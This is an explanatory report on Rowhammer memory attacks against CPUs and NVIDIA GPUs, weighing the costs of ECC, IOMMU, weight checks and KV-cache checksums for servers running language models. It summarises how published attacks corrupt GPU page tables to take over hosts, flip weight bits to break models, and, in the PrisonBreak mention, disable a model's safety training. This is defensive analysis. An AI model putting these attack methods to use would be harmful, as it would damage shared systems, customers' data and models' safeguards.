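The 12.5% is probably an underestimate. Five of the seven attack programs could run only after the test had worked out how the processor assigns addresses to memory banks, and it managed this for only 453 datasets. Blacksmith, by far the most successful program on DDR4, ran to completion in only 299.

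Of the 453 datasets where the test found the mapping, about 21% had bit flips. The paper gives 27.8%, but that figure counts all 126 datasets with flips, and the paper's breakdown by processor implies that 29 of those came from tests that failed to find the mapping.

The results for AMD processors and DDR5 are even less informative. The test did not include Zenhammer, which was designed for AMD machines and was the only program then known to flip bits in DDR5. The absence of flips in 83 datasets therefore does not show that DDR5 is safe, and the later Phoenix attack confirmed that it is not.

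Many tests may also have been too short. Flips appeared in 4.7% of three-hour runs, 10.6% of eight-hour runs and 30.7% of 60-hour runs. On one machine, the first flip took more than ten hours. But the 60-hour runs used machines in computer rooms at the researchers' own institution, and those particular machines may explain part of the increase. The shortest runs also used fewer tools to find the address mapping.

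In other ways, the study could overstate the danger. The programs that worked best on DDR4 need one-gibibyte blocks of memory, which an attacker usually cannot get without special privileges. The test also only tried to flip bits, not to take over a machine. Most participants were security researchers, students or other technically minded people, so the sample is a poor guide to cloud servers. Heckel and colleagues think better techniques could raise the share of vulnerable systems to between 20 and 40%.

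In *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) knew of no Rowhammer attack outside academia. They reviewed 32 papers on such attacks and found recurring problems, such as small samples, unrealistic scenarios and exaggerated assumptions about what an attacker can do.

The lack of known cases makes it reasonable for the owner of a private desktop to refuse a large slowdown. It is less reassuring for a cloud provider, which runs code from strangers and could miss an attack that looks like an ordinary memory fault. Attacks have also taken a lot of expert work to develop, but AI agents like those Saroiu and colleagues tested may reduce that work.

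### Would a defence with no benign slowdown be enough?

Microsoft's adoption of Sigries suggests that companies may be more willing to adopt a defence that causes no slowdown. But Microsoft also designed the processor and ran the servers itself, and one case is not enough to tell whether this control or the lack of slowdown mattered more.

A design like FiRM-P would remove the main objection that customers raise with a company that sells processors to others. It would also protect old DDR5 modules moved into a new machine, which PRAC could not do. But the company would still have to design the feature, resolve the uncertainty about DRFM with each memory maker, and test the results. It would struggle to recover that investment from buyers who cannot measure the protection and have never seen an attack.

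A defence that didn't slow ordinary programs would therefore do more to stop owners from switching protection off than to persuade makers to include it. Once it was in the processor, the maker could enable it by default with little risk of complaints about speed. Large buyers could encourage makers to include it by making tested Rowhammer protection a condition of purchase, much as Loughlin and colleagues wanted them to press memory makers for disclosure.

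## What does error correction cost on GPUs, and does it work?

Owners of NVIDIA's workstation graphics cards (GPUs) can switch on one Rowhammer defence themselves, error correction (ECC), which takes up about 6% of the card's memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. NVIDIA recommended it in July 2025 after the first Rowhammer attack on one of its cards, and it stopped every GPU attack published over the following year. In August 2026, researchers got past it on one model. On that model, ECC still corrects nearly all flipped bits, but an attacker can use the rest to crash the card or, after days of preparation, take over the host computer.

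### Where a graphics card keeps its check bits

Unlike a server's memory module, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory has no extra chips or wires for check bits. The NVIDIA RTX A6000, the card in most of this research, has 12 memory chips that supply 32 bits each, and all 384 wires carry data. With ECC on, the card therefore stores the check bits in a reserved part of its ordinary memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) report in *GPUHammer* that this reduces capacity by 6.5%, or about 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes.

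Check bits also use bandwidth, because the memory controller has to fetch them separately. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, describe a layout with two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, which is 6.25%. If the controller also fetches check bits 32 bytes at a time, one fetch covers 16 pieces of data. A program that reads memory in order then needs one extra fetch for every 16, which takes up

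1 ÷ 17 ≈ 6% of the bandwidth.

A program that jumps between distant addresses might need an extra fetch for almost every read, and could lose up to half its memory bandwidth. GPUHammer measured a loss of at most 12%, much closer to what a program would lose if it read addresses in order.

NVIDIA has not published its error-correcting code. GPUThor infers from the errors the card corrected that the code is SECDED, with one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. Eight check bits are enough to correct any single flip in 128 data bits, but SECDED needs a ninth to detect every double flip, so the inference cannot be quite right. Either the card treats some double flips as single ones, or the real code is more complicated than the inferred one.

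### What one flipped bit did to an image classifier

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. It flipped eight bits in four banks of an A6000, at least one in each. The weakest row needed about 12,300 activations, which Lin and colleagues describe as close to earlier measurements of DDR4. The hammering was single-sided, so this corresponds to a double-sided threshold of roughly 6,150. The attack produced few flips mainly because the card was hard to hammer. GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond as a CPU's, and the card's TRR appeared to track 16 rows per bank.

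Lin and colleagues used the flips to damage five image classifiers whose weights were 16-bit numbers. Such a number has five exponent bits, which set its scale. Changing the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by

2^16 = 65,536,

so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%. The other four, AlexNet, VGG16, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, fell from between 57% and 77% to about 0.1%. Random guessing would do as well on this test, which has 1,000 categories.

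These figures are the largest losses the researchers saw in 50 attempts on each model, with the weights moved to a different place in memory each time. They tried four bit flips. Two hit the highest exponent bit and ruined every model, while the other two hit less important bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. None of the flips they had found would have hit the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. They also assumed that the attacker and the victim took turns on the same card and that ECC was off.

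A classifier that gets nearly everything wrong is easy to notice, and its owner can reload the weights. On this evidence alone, someone who shared a GPU only with trusted colleagues had little reason to accept any slowdown from ECC.

### How much ECC slows a model

Lin and colleagues measured the slowdown on the same A6000. They ran MLPerf Inference 4.1, a standard set of machine-learning benchmarks, and sample programs for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. The machine-learning programs ran 3 to 10% slower with ECC on, similar to the 5 to 8% by which PRAC would probably slow a busy server. With a 10% slowdown, an operator with 100 cards would need 11 more to do the same work.

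The slowdown varies because programs depend on memory to different degrees. If bandwidth falls by 12%, a program that waits for memory all the time takes 1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.136 times as long. One that waits for a share f of its running time takes longer by

f × 13.6%.

By this rough estimate, a program that slows down by 3% spends 22% of its time waiting for memory, and one that slows down by 10% spends about 74%.

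How much speed a particular model loses to ECC also depends on the batch size, the number of inputs the card processes together, so an owner can't predict the loss from a range for a whole benchmark suite. With a batch of 32, the card can read the model's weights from memory once and do 32 times as much arithmetic with them as it would for a single input. Larger batches should therefore lose less speed to ECC, at least until the inputs and intermediate results take up most of the memory traffic.

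Lin and colleagues say that systems leave ECC off by default because of these overheads. Amazon and Google let cloud customers disable it on rented GPUs. The GPUThor team rented three cards from a provider that did not let them turn ECC on. Consumer cards lack ECC, according to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*.

On 9 July 2025, NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer with a notice advising customers to enable system-level ECC, which the memory controller performs. The date comes from a report in The Register that Nussbacher (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists the products covered, which run from the Volta generation to Blackwell. The advice was sound against GPUHammer, because that attack never produced two flips close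 enough together to defeat SECDED.

### From damaged models to control of the host

Three attacks published in April 2026 made it much riskier to leave ECC off. GDDRHammer, GeForge and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) all corrupt the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program on the card may use. A program that changes its own entries can read and alter other programs' data on the card, and may then be able to reach the host computer's main memory.

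That depends largely on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device may access. The table shows what each attack achieved and the flip rates listed in the GPUThor paper.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Control of the host | Blocked by ECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | not attempted | yes |
| GeForge | 18 | only with the IOMMU off | yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | even with the IOMMU on | yes |
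| GDDRHammer | 758 | only with the IOMMU off | yes |

Many machines run with the IOMMU off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes this as the default in BIOS settings, and the GPUThor paper calls it common on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Turning the IOMMU on blocks the routes that GeForge and GDDRHammer take to the host. GPUBreach gets around it by exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver, according to its researchers, quoted in BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. The IOMMU doesn't protect data on the card itself, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPUBreach could extract secret keys from NVIDIA's cryptography library.

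GDDRHammer appears to be able to take control of the host. Andrew Kwong, one of its developers, described the result as "complete compromise of the machine", and the GPUThor paper lists it among the attacks that gained full privileges with the IOMMU off. Security Affairs wrote that it could not take control of the host, but this appears to be a mistake.

ECC stopped all of these attacks because the few bits they flipped were spread out, with at most one in each protected block. In April 2026, enabling ECC slowed a card by up to 10% but protected the whole computer from these attacks. Owners of consumer cards could not get this protection. Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* (2026) reports that GeForge flipped up to 1,171 bits on one such card, the RTX 3060.

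### GPUThor and the flips that ECC cannot correct

GPUThor produced about 100 to 500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as GDDRHammer. Its developers, at the University of Toronto, also created GPUHammer and GPUBreach. They hammered four banks on each of four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with ECC off. They spent 24 hours on each bank, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

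| Card | Memory | Flips per gigabyte | 16-byte blocks with two flips | 16-byte blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 16 GB | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 20 GB | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 24 GB | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The attack succeeded partly because TRR acts so rarely on these cards. The researchers found that it refreshes suspected victim rows only about once every 72 refresh intervals, or about every 137 microseconds at 1.9 microseconds per interval. By comparison, TRR acted on every second or fourth refresh command in the SK hynix DDR4 modules that Kamadan and colleagues examined.

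ECC would still have corrected nearly all of this damage. The 16 banks had about 188,600 flips in total. Those in blocks with two or three flips numbered

387 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 780,

or 0.4%. But an attacker can search for those few blocks.

### When error correction stops the card

The team could test GPUThor with ECC enabled only on the A6000, which it owned. An early version of the paper covered one bank, for which The Hacker News reports 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in a day. The published version covers four banks and reports 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The uncorrectable errors average 23.5 per day of hammering, or about one an hour.

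When an Ampere workstation card detects an error it cannot correct, it stops every program and stays unusable until someone resets it. Other customers on a shared card lose their work even if their own data is intact. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which getting a cloud GPU machine running again took 0.3 hours on average. With 24 ÷ 23.5 ≈ 1.02 hours of hammering before each crash, the share of time lost is

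0.3 ÷ (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 22.7%.

At the early version's rate of 11 errors a day, the same formula gives 12% downtime. The researchers estimate that the more vulnerable A5000, which nobody has tested with ECC on, would crash every 20 minutes and be out of action 47% of the time.

Attacks on memory with ECC can thus also cause delays, through crashes, and these are worse than most of the slowdowns in earlier sections. At a threshold of 1,000, PRAC would slow other programs by a factor of about 1.1, but they would keep their results, whereas a crash stops them and destroys unsaved work. Still, without ECC the same flips would have damaged data without warning, and most owners would rather have a crash than a wrong answer they never discover.

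Repeated errors can also use up the card's spare rows. After each uncorrectable error, the card permanently replaces the affected row at the next reset, but each bank has only eight spares. After the ninth error in a bank, the card is marked as defective and qualifies for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. A customer could therefore use Rowhammer to get a new card, so NVIDIA might bear some of the cost of a weakness in another company's memory.

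Silent corruption is rarer but more dangerous. When three bits in a block flipped, the A6000 changed a fourth, logged a corrected error and let the program continue. An administrator reading the error log would see signs that the protection had worked.

### Did anyone take over a host with ECC on?

Press reports on the GPUThor attack contradict each other. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack gained root access, meaning full control of the host's operating system, on all four cards with error correction (ECC) enabled. Kaspersky's *GPUThor*, by Enoch Root (2026), reported that the researchers had not managed to run code of their choice at all.

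The paper reports root access with ECC on for only one card, the A6000. The team gained root access on the other three cards with ECC off.

The researchers demonstrated the takeover in two ways. The first used the silent corruption and reused the GPUBreach attack, and it worked even with the IOMMU on. The second used uncorrectable errors. The card takes up to ten milliseconds to shut down after detecting one, and running programs can use the damaged data until then. That was long enough to take over a host with the IOMMU off, but the researchers do not report doing so with it on. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in places where an attacker could use them.

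The demonstration assumed that the attacker had the card to itself, which makes data's location in memory easier to predict. Other customers on a shared cloud card would disturb where data is placed, and the team did not demonstrate a takeover with ECC on under those conditions. The method that defeats both ECC and the IOMMU also depends on a single silent corruption found in four banks of one A6000. Other A6000s might have more such corruptions or none. The A5000 had two triple flips in four banks, which suggests that some cards would be easier targets.

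ECC did make the attack much slower. With ECC off, gaining root access on the A6000 took 1.1 minutes. With it on, the final stage took less than two minutes, but the preparation took about four days, roughly 5,000 times as long as the whole attack without ECC. That delay may justify ECC's 3 to 10% slowdown for an operator whose customers rent a card for a few hours, but it is less useful to a company that lets an untrusted program run for weeks.

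### What NVIDIA now recommends

The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and The Next Web dates the company's public notice to 21 August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research institutions, NVIDIA still recommends ECC, as it did in 2025, but now says that owners should combine it with the IOMMU and not treat it as a complete defence. NVIDIA also recommends watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing who shares each card, and using data-centre products where security matters most.

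The notice came without a patch, and a driver update alone cannot fully solve the problem. No complete fix appears to have followed by early December 2026. According to The Next Web, the researchers say a complete fix would need new hardware.

Monitoring the error counts adds almost no overhead and makes ECC more useful. During an attack, ECC should correct many single flips before an exploitable group appears, so a sudden rise in corrected errors is a warning. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops increasing, so an operator would have to check it often and act early in the rise.

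The GPUHammer paper suggests another low-overhead measure. NVIDIA's driver tends to put large blocks of data in the same physical memory each time a program runs, so an attacker can reuse what they learned in earlier runs. Changing the arrangement for every run would prevent this. It could slow programs somewhat, because scattered data makes address translation less efficient, but Lin and colleagues did not measure the slowdown. The change might help more with ECC on, because an attacker could then lose four days of preparation.

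Buying a newer card may help as well. GPUThor flipped no bits on workstation cards from the next generation, Ada, or on a consumer card with GDDR6X, a faster variant of GDDR6. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA also saw no flips on the GDDR6X cards it tested, possibly because some of these cards use RFM, the command that Jattke and colleagues never saw desktop processors send. But GPUThor developed its attack on Ampere cards and tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of the others. DDR5 looked similarly safe until Phoenix, so these results are weak grounds for turning ECC off on a newer card.

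Stronger error correction could repair several flips in a block, but it would need more check bits, which on a GDDR6 card would take up more memory and bandwidth. RFM, PRAC or a tracker in the GPU's memory controller would prevent flips instead of repairing them. Lin and colleagues consider all three promising but write that the overhead of such defences on GPUs remains unexplored. Slowdowns measured on CPUs are a poor guide to those on GPUs. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so it can often do other work while one request waits, which would hide some of the delay from PRAC's slower row closing. But it also uses far more bandwidth, so a defence that regularly stops several banks could slow it more than a CPU.

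## What choices does this leave for machines that serve large models?

The risk depends mostly on whose code runs on the card, because in every GPU attack described above the attacker ran their own program on it. A company that runs only its own software can get good protection with very little overhead, but a provider that rents shares of a GDDR6 card to strangers has no low-overhead setting that makes sharing safe.

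The type of memory matters too. Most data-centre accelerators, including NVIDIA's A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of the GDDR6 in workstation cards. HBM stacks layers of DRAM, and researchers have tested it much less for Rowhammer.

### Can Rowhammer flip bits in HBM?

Rowhammer can flip bits in HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) tested six HBM2 chips on programmable boards with refresh and error correction turned off. Every row they tested had bit flips. The weakest row needed 14,531 activations of each neighbour, which took 1.3 milliseconds. Recent DDR5 needs 5,000 to 12,000. The weakest row that GPUHammer found on the A6000 needed about 12,300 activations of a single neighbour, which is roughly equivalent to activating two neighbours 6,150 times each.

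In one chip, about 975,000 of 18 million 64-bit words had three or more flips, more than SECDED error correction can reliably handle. Some words had 16 flips. Olgun and colleagues mention a code that could correct that many, but it needs three check bits for every four data bits.

These counts overstate what an attacker could achieve, because refresh and TRR would prevent many of the flips. But TRR would not prevent all of them. In the one chip whose TRR the team analysed, it could act only at every 17th refresh command, or about every 66 microseconds, and the team got past it with refresh running normally. However, they used a test board that controls every command sent to the memory, which a program on a GPU cannot do.

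Attacks on real accelerators have found nothing so far.

| Memory | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | six chips on test boards, ECC off | flips in every tested row |
| HBM2 | NVIDIA A30 | no flips in 1 GB with GPUThor |
| HBM2e | NVIDIA A100 | no flips with GPUHammer |
| HBM3 | NVIDIA H100 | no published attempt found |

The lack of observed flips on the A100 is weak evidence that it is safe. GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer on the A6000, but its developers report no test on an A100. In the GPUHammer paper, Lin and colleagues suggest that the A100's memory may have a higher threshold or a better TRR. They also suggest that on-die ECC may have corrected flips before the researchers could see them, in which case the memory is more vulnerable than it looks.

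### Does on-die ECC make an H100 safe?

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the H100 and the RTX 5090, a consumer card with GDDR7, are "not affected" because they have on-die ECC. According to TechSpot, Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature turn it on automatically. On the GPUHammer website, Lin and colleagues write more cautiously that on-die ECC "likely masks single-bit flips" and that future attacks may get past it by flipping several bits at once. They inferred this from the design and do not report testing the H100 or the RTX 5090.

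On-die ECC probably makes an H100 harder to attack, but nobody has shown that it makes one safe. DDR5 chips also have on-die ECC, and Phoenix still took over a computer that used them.

On-die ECC can also hide the corrected errors that would warn an operator of an attack. A clearer benefit of server GPUs from the A100 onward is that they can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, as Lin and colleagues explain in the GPUThor paper. An attacker could no longer stop every customer's work with one error, as they can on the A6000. This does not help against silent corruption, because no error is detected.

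ECC also does not reduce the advertised capacity of HBM, which has cells set aside for check bits. The buyer has already paid for those cells in the price of the accelerator and gains little by turning ECC off. On a GDDR6 card, the check bits instead take up ordinary memory that a server generating text could otherwise use.

### Why ECC on GDDR6 is expensive for text generation

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the GPU reads nearly all of the model's weights but does little arithmetic with each one. If the model has eight billion weights of two bytes each, the GPU reads about 16 GB per token.

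Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, ran a model of this size, Qwen3-8B, on an NVIDIA DGX Spark workstation. It generated 13.7 tokens per second for one request at a time, which requires

13.7 × 16 GB ≈ 219 GB per second.

That is about 80% of the 273 GB per second that the workstation's memory can deliver, so memory bandwidth largely determined the speed.

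Servers use bandwidth more efficiently by generating a token for many conversations each time they read the weights. Spare memory limits how many conversations fit, because each needs a KV cache. This cache stores a "key" and a "value" for every earlier token, which the model uses to relate new text to what came before. The space needed per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

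The 2 is for the key and the value. A head is one of several parallel units in a layer that look up earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, eight key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. With two bytes per number, each token takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so it needs 144 KiB per token, which matches the 2.25 MiB that Yamamoto and Matsuura give for a block of 16 tokens.

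On an A6000, ECC takes up 6.5% of 48 GB, or about 3.1 GB. At 128 KiB per token, that is room for

3.12 GB ÷ 131,072 bytes ≈ 23,800 tokens,

or about six conversations of 4,000 tokens each.

All of this loss comes out of the cache, because the weights still need the same space. With 16 GB of weights, the cache shrinks from 32 GB to 28.9 GB, or by almost 10%. With 32 GB of weights, it would shrink by almost 20%.

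A busy server loses bandwidth as well. Suppose the A6000's memory is full, and the card reads all of it to generate one token for every conversation. With ECC on, it reads 44.9 GB instead of 48 GB, but at 88% of the speed if it loses the full 12% of bandwidth measured in the worst case. Each round then takes

(44.9 ÷ 0.88) ÷ 48 ≈ 1.06 times as long,

and it serves about 10% fewer conversations. Total output falls to 0.90 ÷ 1.06, or about 85% of what it was. If ECC used only 6% of the bandwidth, output would fall by about 9%.

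The 3 to 10% slowdown measured in benchmarks probably leaves out the conversations that no longer fit in memory, so an operator whose cards have no memory to spare should plan for a loss of 9 to 15%. On a card with spare memory, only the lost bandwidth matters.

### What can a weight check catch?

An operator can regularly check the model's weights for changes, instead of correcting errors in all of memory. The simplest way is to compute a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, and compare it with a stored copy. The GPU has to read every weight once, which takes about as much memory traffic as generating one token. At the A6000's 768 GB per second, reading 16 GB of weights takes 21 milliseconds. One check a minute would use about 0.035% of the card's time, if the GPU can compute the checksum as fast as it reads the weights.

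Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of check in *LM-Fix*. After each answer, the model processes a fixed test prompt, and the software compares the numbers in the model's final layer with stored ones. A damaged weight usually changes these numbers. The team tried the check on ten models on an A100, flipping 500,000 random bits in each, one at a time.

| Model | Slowdown, 200-token test | Flips caught | Slowdown, 1,000-token test | Flips caught |
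|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7% | 96.6% | 28.9% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0% | 93.6% | 17.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.0% | 91.1% | 3.5% | 97.7% |
| Phi 4 mini | 1.4% | 99.8% | 4.5% | 99.9% |

The abstract gives a detection rate above 94%, but the rate fell below that for five of the ten models with the 200-token test. The missed flips were mostly in the least significant bits and barely affected how well the model predicted text. In a test on one model, the check also caught every attack by PrisonBreak, which flips up to 25 chosen bits to disable a model's safety training.

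The slowdowns are for checking the model after every answer of up to 200 tokens. Checking after every tenth answer would cut Llama 3.1 8B's slowdown from 4.0% to about 0.4%, but users might receive up to ten answers from a damaged model before the operator knew. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals are acceptable because Rowhammer attacks take a long time to prepare. That argument was more convincing in 2025, when finding a useful flip on a GPU took many hours, than it is now that GPUThor can find one in under a minute on cards without ECC.

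LM-Fix can also detect faults in the GPU's caches and arithmetic, which a checksum of the weights could miss. But its result must match exactly, and Yamamoto and Matsuura found that a GPU can round numbers slightly differently when it repeats a calculation. An operator would therefore have to run the test under fixed conditions to avoid false alarms.

Other methods repair the weights. LM-Fix can restore up to 50 damaged weights per layer without reloading the model, using extra data equal to 1.9 to 5% of the model's memory. *SANAI* (2026) describes storing error-correcting data inside the weights. With random flips in 6% of the bits, the protected models predicted text about as well as undamaged ones, while unprotected models failed completely. Even in its worst result, on the A5000, GPUThor flipped only about 0.005% of bits. For a server, the time needed to decode the weights will therefore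 matter more than tolerance of even higher error rates.

None of these methods protects the GPU's page tables. An attacker who corrupts those tables can copy the weights or read customers' conversations without changing any weights. Some attacks also reach the host's memory, as Schneier on Security described in 2026, and from there an attacker could turn the check off.

### Who checks the cache?

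Weight checks also miss damage to the KV cache, which can affect many users at once. Many requests to a service begin with the same instructions from the operator. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, keeps one copy of the cache for these instructions and reuses it for every request that begins with them.

Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated the effect of one flipped bit in that copy, using software to flip bits in the stored values in 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B. Depending on the bit's position, between 20% and 92% of the answers changed. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the changed answers were nearly always still coherent. In one example, a list of elements included "Oxygen" instead of "Helium". The damage did not fade over 100 further requests, and requests with a different beginning were unaffected.

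Their remedy is to store a checksum of each shared block and verify it whenever a request reuses the block. It caught all 120 flips in a test and had no measurable effect on speed. That result is hard to apply to a large server. The test used one request at a time, a shared beginning of about 100 tokens, and a machine whose processor and GPU share the same memory. With a separate graphics card, the software would have to copy each block to the processor. For shared instructions of 10,000 tokens, that means

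625 blocks × 2.25 MiB ≈ 1.5 GB

per request, or about 60 milliseconds over a connection that carries 25 GB per second. Computing the checksums on the GPU would avoid most of this copying.

The check would also miss a flip that happens after it runs but before the GPU reads the block. No one has yet used Rowhammer to flip a bit in a chosen block of shared cache. vLLM's maintainers declined the proposed patch because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. That judgement is fair for machines that run only trusted code, but less so for a shared GPU with ECC off.

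### Do separate GPUs or partitions protect customers from each other?

On a time-shared GPU, customers take turns running programs, but their data can stay in memory at the same time. The GPUHammer paper by Lin and colleagues gives the default turn as 250 milliseconds. That is almost eight refresh windows of 32 milliseconds, so an attacker has time to flip bits within a single turn.

Giving each customer a whole GPU prevents customers from damaging each other's data on the card, but it leaves hardware idle. Four customers who each need a quarter of a card would occupy four cards instead of one. Renting out whole cards also does not protect the host, as GPUThor showed on a card that the attacker did not share. The provider therefore still needs ECC, the IOMMU and up-to-date drivers.

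Operators can instead split some data-centre GPUs into hardware partitions, using a feature NVIDIA calls Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Each partition gets its own memory channels, so customers on different partitions never share a bank. Lin and colleagues argue that this would stop GPUHammer from damaging another customer's data, but they did not test it.

Their argument also predates the attacks on page tables. A customer confined to one partition might still be able to corrupt the page tables stored there. Hardware checks may prevent a corrupted entry from giving access to another customer's partition, but researchers do not appear to have tested those checks against Rowhammer. Partitioning is probably much safer than having customers take turns on the same memory, but the only evidence for that is the design itself.

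Partitions also waste memory when customers use the same model. Suppose a provider splits an 80 GB accelerator into four equal parts and runs a copy of the same 16 GB model in each. Each part then has 4 GB left for the cache, enough for about 30,500 tokens, or 122,000 in total. A single copy of the model on the whole accelerator would leave 64 GB, enough for 488,000 tokens.

| Option | What it costs | What risk remains |
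|---|---|---|
| ECC on GDDR6 | 6.5% of memory and 3 to 10% of speed; an estimated 9 to 15% of output on a full card | crashes, and rare flips that ECC cannot correct |
| ECC on HBM | no advertised capacity | several flips close together; untested on an H100 |
| A whole GPU for each customer | idle hardware | attacks on the host |
| Hardware partitions | idle or duplicated memory | untested against Rowhammer |
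| Barring untrusted code | rental income, if customers need to run their own programs | hostile code in trusted software |
| Watching error counters | almost nothing | gives a warning but prevents nothing |
| Weight checks | 1.0 to 7.7% of speed in LM-Fix; less if run rarely | page tables, the cache and theft of the weights |

Error counters are useful only if someone reads them often. GPUThor found about 14,300 flips per bank in a day on the A6000, or about 600 an hour. At that rate, an attack on one bank could take about five hours to cause the few thousand errors beyond which the counter becomes unreliable. A reading takes less than a fifth of a second, so an operator can take one every few minutes. The GPU's record of replaced rows is a poorer warning, because silent corruption does not trigger a replacement.

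### A company that serves its own model

A company might run a model with eight billion weights on 20 A6000 cards, where customers send text over the internet and only the company's own software runs on the machines. The published GPU attacks require the attacker to run a program on the card, so a customer who can send only text has no demonstrated way to carry them out.

The company's best defence is to keep untrusted code off its GPUs, which costs almost nothing if it has no other use for the cards. It should run code that customers upload, or that the model writes for them, on separate machines without access to these GPUs. It also has to be careful with third-party software, because a hostile program hidden in an update would get past this defence. Turning on the IOMMU would limit the damage, though GPUBreach showed that the driver also needs to be up to date.

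The main reason to use ECC is then to protect against ordinary memory faults. If all 20 cards are running at capacity, losing 9 to 15% of their output to ECC means buying two to four more. A company whose answers affect medical or financial decisions has good reason to pay for the extra cards, because ECC protects the cache as well as the weights. A company that runs a casual chatbot could reasonably leave ECC off and check the weights once a minute, accepting that a fault in the cache might occasionally spoil an answer.

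If the company uses A100 or H100 accelerators, it should leave ECC on, because ECC takes up none of their advertised memory. Giving each customer a separate GPU or partition would add little protection, since customers cannot run programs on the hardware.

### A provider that rents shares of a GPU to strangers

Suppose a provider lets four unrelated customers run their own programs on one A6000, each needing about a quarter of the card. With ECC off, one customer could corrupt another's model or take over the host within minutes. With ECC on, a takeover would be much slower and less certain, but a hostile customer could still crash the card repeatedly, and the downtime could cost the provider more than ECC does.

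GPUThor's developers recommend that providers avoid sharing GPUs between customers and restrict untrusted GPU programs, according to The Hacker News. EGI SVG (2026), which issues security advisories for a European research computing network, also tells sites with GDDR6 cards to avoid sharing them, to enable ECC, and to limit and monitor access.

If the provider keeps its A6000s, it should rent each one to a single customer at a time, with ECC and the IOMMU on, and read the error counters every few minutes. Four customers then need four cards instead of one, which quadruples the hardware cost per customer. The provider should also check for replaced rows before it rents a card to the next customer, because an attack can use up the spare rows.

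A partitioned HBM accelerator would probably be a better investment for customers with small workloads. It keeps their data in separate banks, has ECC that doesn't reduce the advertised capacity, and can confine an uncorrectable error to one program. Researchers have not tested this separation against Rowhammer, so the provider should still offer whole accelerators to customers with valuable models or private data.

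Many customers may not need to run their own programs. If they only want answers from a standard model, the provider can run the model and accept only text from them. This keeps attackers' code off the GPU and lets all these customers share one copy of the weights.
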